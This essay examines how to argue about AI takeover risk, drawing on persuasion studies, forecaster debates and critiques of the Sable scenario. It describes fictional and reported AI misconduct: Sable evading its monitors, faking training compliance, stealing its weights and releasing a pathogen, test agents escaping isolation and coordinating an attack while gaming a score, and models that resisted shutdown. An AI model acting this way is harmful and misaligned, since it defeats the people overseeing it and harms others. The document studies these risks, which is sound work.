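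How compelling readers found an argument was also a poor guide to whether it persuaded them. As a control, AI Impacts told some readers that AI might contribute substantially to music production, and presented this as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity. Readers rated this argument the third most compelling of the eleven, but it ranked third from the bottom at raising their estimates. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

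The largest effect, which the group hadn't set out to study, came from counterarguments. In rounds that listed them under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. When the group removed the counterarguments, estimates went up overall. A commenter suggested following each counterargument with a reply, to see whether estimates would rise again. A speaker who describes how a takeover would happen may therefore leave listeners less worried than before if they hear an objection straight afterwards. But the outcome-only argument also appeared with counterarguments, so the poll doesn't show that they do more to weaken an argument that names a mechanism.

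People may also respond to detail because it helps them picture what would happen. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment, led by Tabi Ward, with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each read a short story about one risk, such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition or AI-designed chemical weapons. Some versions followed a single victim and others gave statistics. All the stories raised concern, but those with a single victim raised it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid. Ward's team estimated the difference at 0.06 (p = 0.016).

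Describing a victim vividly is different from naming a mechanism, though. A speaker could describe one family's last day without explaining how the AI won, or explain a supply chain in detail without moving anyone. A commenter on the post who mostly wants to communicate the risk of takeover doubted that the finding applied to that risk, and thought that being too specific seemed to backfire. However, the most compelling story in the experiment was a hypothetical one about the victim of an AI-designed nerve agent.

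Existential risk may be an unpopular topic under either framing. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk mobilised them least of all the themes. Concern rose more when messages were about nearer harms, such as lost jobs or damage to mental health. This finding is useful to campaigners, but it concerns what makes people act, and people can believe a claim without acting on it.

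Experts also seem hard to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts read different pieces about safety. They liked an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell best, but whichever piece they read, their opinions shifted towards concern by similarly small amounts, which could have been due to chance. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a science book talk at Harvard in March 2026. Such a survey can detect a change in views but can't show which part of the talk caused it, and people who attend a talk on AI risk are unlikely to be typical.

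### Adding weak arguments to strong ones

Adding a weaker mechanism to a strong one may make the case less persuasive. If a speaker lists several, a listener who rejects one still has the others. That helps if listeners add up the arguments, but psychologists have evidence that they often do something closer to averaging. Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Ronald Lemley reported in 1981 that people make less extreme predictions when they get irrelevant facts along with informative ones, which is called the *dilution effect*. Suppose a listener scores one mechanism 9 out of 10 for strength and another 3. If the listener averages them, the pair scores 6, and the speaker would have done better to present only the first.

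Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017), in *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct-to-Consumer Drug Advertisements*, asked whether weak but relevant information has the same effect. They ran six experiments with 3,059 Americans. In one, half the participants heard a real 78-second advertisement for the antidepressant Cymbalta, and the rest heard a version that left out three minor side effects and was three seconds shorter. People who heard the full list rated the side effects as less severe overall. They also remembered more of the serious side effects (3.18 on average, against 2.78 in the other group), so inattention doesn't explain the result.

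Printed advertisements for other drugs gave similar results. Across the experiments, the average effect was 0.285 standard deviations, with a plausible range of about 0.20 to 0.37, which psychologists would usually call small. The effect disappeared when the researchers printed the serious side effects in large, bold red type and the minor ones in ordinary black, presumably because readers then gave the serious ones more weight.

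If this carries over to AI, a speaker with one good mechanism and three doubtful ones should give only the good one, or make very clear which one the case depends on. But it may not carry over well. Nobody disputes that a drug can cause a dry mouth, but a listener may think a proposed nanomachine is impossible, and a critic can use it to discredit the speaker, which could do much more damage than averaging. The experiments also used lists of separate items, so they provide little evidence about adding steps to a single story. In several of them, the minor side effects had no direct effect on how attractive people found the drug, which suggests that diluting a judgement doesn't always change what people want to do.

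Within a single story, extra detail can have the opposite effect. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Some read only about the suspension. Others read about a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a suspension, and on average they gave it a higher probability, although an invasion *and* a suspension can't be more likely than a suspension. The study didn't involve AI, but it did compare an outcome given with a mechanism to the same outcome given without one. The forecasters could easily imagine the invasion, and a mechanism that strikes people as science fiction might not make an outcome seem more likely in the same way.

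### Eight weeks of argument between forecasters

Most of these experiments took minutes and used people with no particular interest in the subject. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in 2024, describes a project in which 22 people spent eight weeks on the subject in spring 2023. The eleven sceptics were nine "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and two experts. The other eleven participants were experts worried about AI. They all read background material, talked online and by video, and looked for *cruxes*, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert spent 31.

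| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

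The two groups barely converged, and many participants didn't credit the arguments for the changes they did make. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that specialists and superforecasters in an earlier and larger tournament argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side materially changed the other's views.

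Neither study assigned participants to a framing, so neither shows which would have worked better. But the Forecasting Research Institute did learn a good deal about why the sceptics weren't persuaded. They doubted that theoretical arguments with many steps help predict the future, while the concerned group was more willing to trust such arguments. The sceptics also assumed from the start that the world usually changes slowly. One of the main disagreements was whether killing all humans would remain difficult for an advanced AI. That question is close to "how would it win?", but it concerns extinction rather than control.

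A sceptic like this has reason to distrust a long mechanism. The unpredictable-opponent framing isn't obviously better, because it also depends on several premises that nobody has observed together. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more. One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But the institute expected that resolving one of its best cruxes would close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap between the median pair.

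The comments under the results raise a different possibility, that each side thought the *other* was relying on a long chain. One commenter noticed that the concerned group's summary of its own position began with the point that avoiding extinction "requires many things to go right". The sceptics left this point out of their summary of that position. Someone who thinks survival requires many things to go right won't be troubled when a critic refutes one step in a story about how things go wrong.

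Another commenter thought people worried about AI takeover needed more theory simply because they were arguing against precedent, while a sceptic could point out that nothing like this had ever happened. Someone replied that this may explain why the arguments are long but doesn't make them more reliable.

### The Sable story

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use both framings. They argue in general terms that a superintelligence would win and tell a detailed story about one way it could.

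A company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable and sets it to work on hard mathematics for sixteen hours, using 200,000 AI chips. Sable begins to reason in its own language, but its monitors fail to flag this, and it decides to escape. It shapes its answers so that further training will preserve its plans. After Galvanic releases a version to customers, some copies steal Sable's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and run them on rented computers. Sable steals cryptocurrency, recruits human helpers and starts building robots.

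Sable, the AI in the scenario, needs people to maintain its computers, so instead of a plague that kills everybody, it releases one that feels like a mild cold and gives people cancer a month later. Desperate for cures, governments and companies give Sable enormous computing power and let AI do the work of the sick. Sable eventually makes itself superintelligent and stops needing people, and humanity dies. The most exotic technology, including tiny molecular machines, appears near the end.

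The plot handles the maintenance problem much like the LessWrong commenter's scenario, in which an AI controls the only medicine for a disease, but here a whole economy keeps working instead of a few captives. This also means that the pathogen serves to gain control, and the killing comes later.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that the scenario "isn't a prediction", and that they wanted one that was "especially slow and comprehensible". In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* they describe a faster version, in which Galvanic tells Sable to improve itself as much as possible and the story jumps almost from its opening to its last chapter. They consider this version entirely plausible but expected readers to find it less so. They also doubt that readers would have accepted a story in which a company released a pornographic anime companion and won a Defense Department contract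 while its chatbot was calling itself Hitler, which is roughly what happened at xAI.

### What the reviewers attacked

The disclaimer didn't stop reviewers from criticising the story, but it may have influenced what they concluded from its faults. In his review on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander was much harder on the story than on the argument. He puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 25% and called the book impressive, but he thought the scenario sounded like "unnecessarily dramatic sci-fi". Its twists include stolen cryptocurrency, AI boyfriends and secret copies, and each one gives readers another chance to decide that the whole thing is crazy. The book slows the plot down to make it believable, but there was still too much happening in it for Alexander, a sympathetic reader.

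Alexander had worked with the *AI 2027* team and prefers its scenario, in which people gradually hand the economy to a misaligned AI because it is profitable. He suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares are still answering critics from around 2005, who insisted that nobody would be foolish enough to connect an AI to the internet. On his reading, their scenario includes dramatic hacks to explain how an AI could gain power that people might now give it voluntarily.

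Alexander's objection to *parallel scaling* is about more than style. This new ability lets Sable think better the more chips it runs on, and takes it from safe to dangerous very suddenly. He complains that the authors seem to have invented a technology that exactly justifies their disagreement with more moderate forecasters, who expect many competing AIs to improve over years. If they think such a jump is likely, he wants an argument for it. Although an illustration can't be false in the way a forecast can, it can still include a disputed assumption without defending it, so calling the story an illustration doesn't answer his complaint.

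In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) mainly criticises the book's argument. He asks how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed, and what will happen before anyone builds one, and he thinks the book settles none of these questions. He points out that intelligence isn't the same as power and that other people and AI systems would resist. He uses the story mostly as a source of ideas for defence. Sable might fail if a real Galvanic investigated once its AI began thinking in an unfamiliar language, if it guarded the weights better, or if laboratories were more careful. Readers can't use the Stockfish comparison this way because it has no obstacles to strengthen.

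Kraus also criticized the story, mostly for how its humans behave. Galvanic does no real safety testing, even though Sable can solve one of the greatest problems in mathematics. Intelligence agencies blame Sable's hacking on people, and nobody suspects AI during a plague that lasts for years. Kraus finds this behavior unrealistic today and even less plausible in a world that already has AI as capable as Sable.

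Two other critics focused almost entirely on the argument. Barnett and colleagues called its claims about AI motives unfalsifiable, and Quirk objected to the certainty that the phrase "easy call" suggests. None of the four tried to refute the book by refuting Sable, so none committed the weak man fallacy. But these critics are unusually well informed, and an ordinary reader might not separate the story from the argument so carefully.

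Alexander offers a theory about those readers in his review. People hear many warnings that would change everything if true, such as those about falling sperm counts or dying bees. They can't investigate them all, so they wait for firmer evidence and find some reason for waiting, such as the lack of a precise model. He suggests that a convincing book might spend less time on the case for danger and more on why AI deserves an exception to this habit. If he is right, the lack of a mechanism may not be what holds back a listener who asks "how would it win?", and supplying one will only lead to another question.

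### A version closer to current AI

In March 2026 the careers charity 80,000 Hours released a retelling of the Sable story on its YouTube channel, AI in Context. The announcement, *If someone builds it, does everyone die?*, says the charity's earlier videos had touched on the book's claim without addressing it directly. The presenter interviewed Soares for five hours, and the video also includes critics of the book.

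AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists eight changes the video made to the book's scenario. The video leaves out Sable's long-term memory and its use of smaller or specialised versions of itself, and these two changes were made only to fit the story and the book's main arguments into 40 minutes. The other six were at least partly meant to make Sable more like existing systems. For example, the video's Sable has no parallel scaling, runs as many separate copies instead of one enormous mind, reasons in ordinary *tokens* (the pieces of text that language models process) instead of strings of numbers, and retrains itself directly instead of subtly influencing Galvanic's training.

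AI in Context says it made these changes to show viewers that a dangerous situation might not need any major breakthrough, not to criticize the book's realism. The changes remove the technology that Alexander disliked most, so a critic has fewer inventions to reject. But they also make Sable's task harder in one respect, because developers can read tokens. A viewer who accepts the more familiar AI may reasonably ask why nobody at Galvanic looked at what it was writing.

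The video's companion page, 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, adds a reading list on how realistic the story is. The list links parts of the plot to evidence about real systems, including models that resisted being shut down and one that seemed to notice it was being tested. Sceptics can check this evidence, as the forecasters wanted. There is no such evidence for the later steps, such as getting an entire economy to depend on a hostile AI, because nobody has observed them.

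### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky's 2022 argument removes another exotic assumption, superintelligence itself. Karnofsky supposes that AI systems are only about as capable as people and asks how many there could be. *For FAI* had called for this kind of case, one that relies on ordinary means, in 2013.

Karnofsky's answer depends on training a model taking far more computing than running it. Suppose that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 calculations and that running one copy takes 10^14 calculations a second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, which is about 317 million years, or 317 million copies for a year. He similarly estimated that whoever trained such a system could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. If the copies worked together against humanity, people would face something like a hostile nation,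 even if none of the copies were geniuses. The copies could earn money, pay human allies and try to secure computers that nobody else could switch off.

Karnofsky's argument combines the two framings fairly well. He doesn't have to predict the AIs' plan, but he gives a reason to expect them to be strong, and listeners can check it with arithmetic or change the inputs. If each copy needed 100 times as much computing power, for example, there would be about 3 million copies, which is closer to the size of a large company than a large country.

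The weak points in Karnofsky's argument concern how the copies would relate to people and to one another. The copies would start on other people's computers, doing work that someone is paying for and may be watching. They would also have to act together, and titotal doubted that even superintelligences would do that reliably. Their numbers would help whichever side they joined. Kraus counts a large population of AIs as a possible defence, since billions of capable agents might stop any one of them from taking over. He reports Yudkowsky and Soares's reply that people wouldn't know how to keep any of these agents on their side, so the agents might cooperate with one another and leave humans out.

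### What a real incident can add

In July 2026, a group of AI agents cooperated in an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking abilities when they broke in. OpenAI published a technical report in August, and METR published the results of its own brief investigation. According to METR, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

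This is much better evidence for the argument that AI could take over than a story about the same events would have been. A critic can no longer say that AI agents won't get around their isolation, or that hundreds of them can't coordinate against a real target. It also partly answers the doubt about Karnofsky's argument. However, about 500 of the agents took no part, and agents from one developer in one test have more reason to cooperate than rival systems with different goals.

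The incident is weaker evidence about what AI systems would want. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked. A believer in instrumental convergence can point out that agents with a very modest goal broke into a company to pursue it. A sceptic can answer that the test rewarded that sort of behaviour, and that wanting a better score is very different from wanting control of the world. Both readings fit what METR found. The forecasters' crux was about an AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown, which is different from this attack, so sceptics in that exchange wouldn't have to consider the crux settled.

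The agents also lost. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and by 20 July OpenAI had found that its own agents had probably carried it out and had moved to contain them. That week's delay would worry anyone who expects a faster or better-hidden attack. But a takeover means control that humans cannot reverse, and these events don't show that the agents could have kept what they had gained, operated without OpenAI's computers, or resisted a determined effort to stop them.

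Confirming one step of a mechanism helps a proponent less than refuting one helps a critic. Suppose a takeover needs five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of working, so that the chance of all five working is about 3%. If an incident proves that one step works, that chance rises to about 6%, but proof that the step can't work would reduce it to zero. The rise is larger if the evidence also makes the other steps look easier, as evidence of successful coordination might.

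Incidents are also a biased sample, because people can investigate only the ones they notice, and those are mostly cases in which the AI was careless, unlucky or not trying to hide. A long series of failed attacks could mean that humans are good at stopping AI systems, or that the systems weren't yet capable enough to succeed. To tell these explanations apart, investigators would need to know how close each attack came to succeeding, what stopped it, and whether the same defence would work against a stronger system that had read the incident report.
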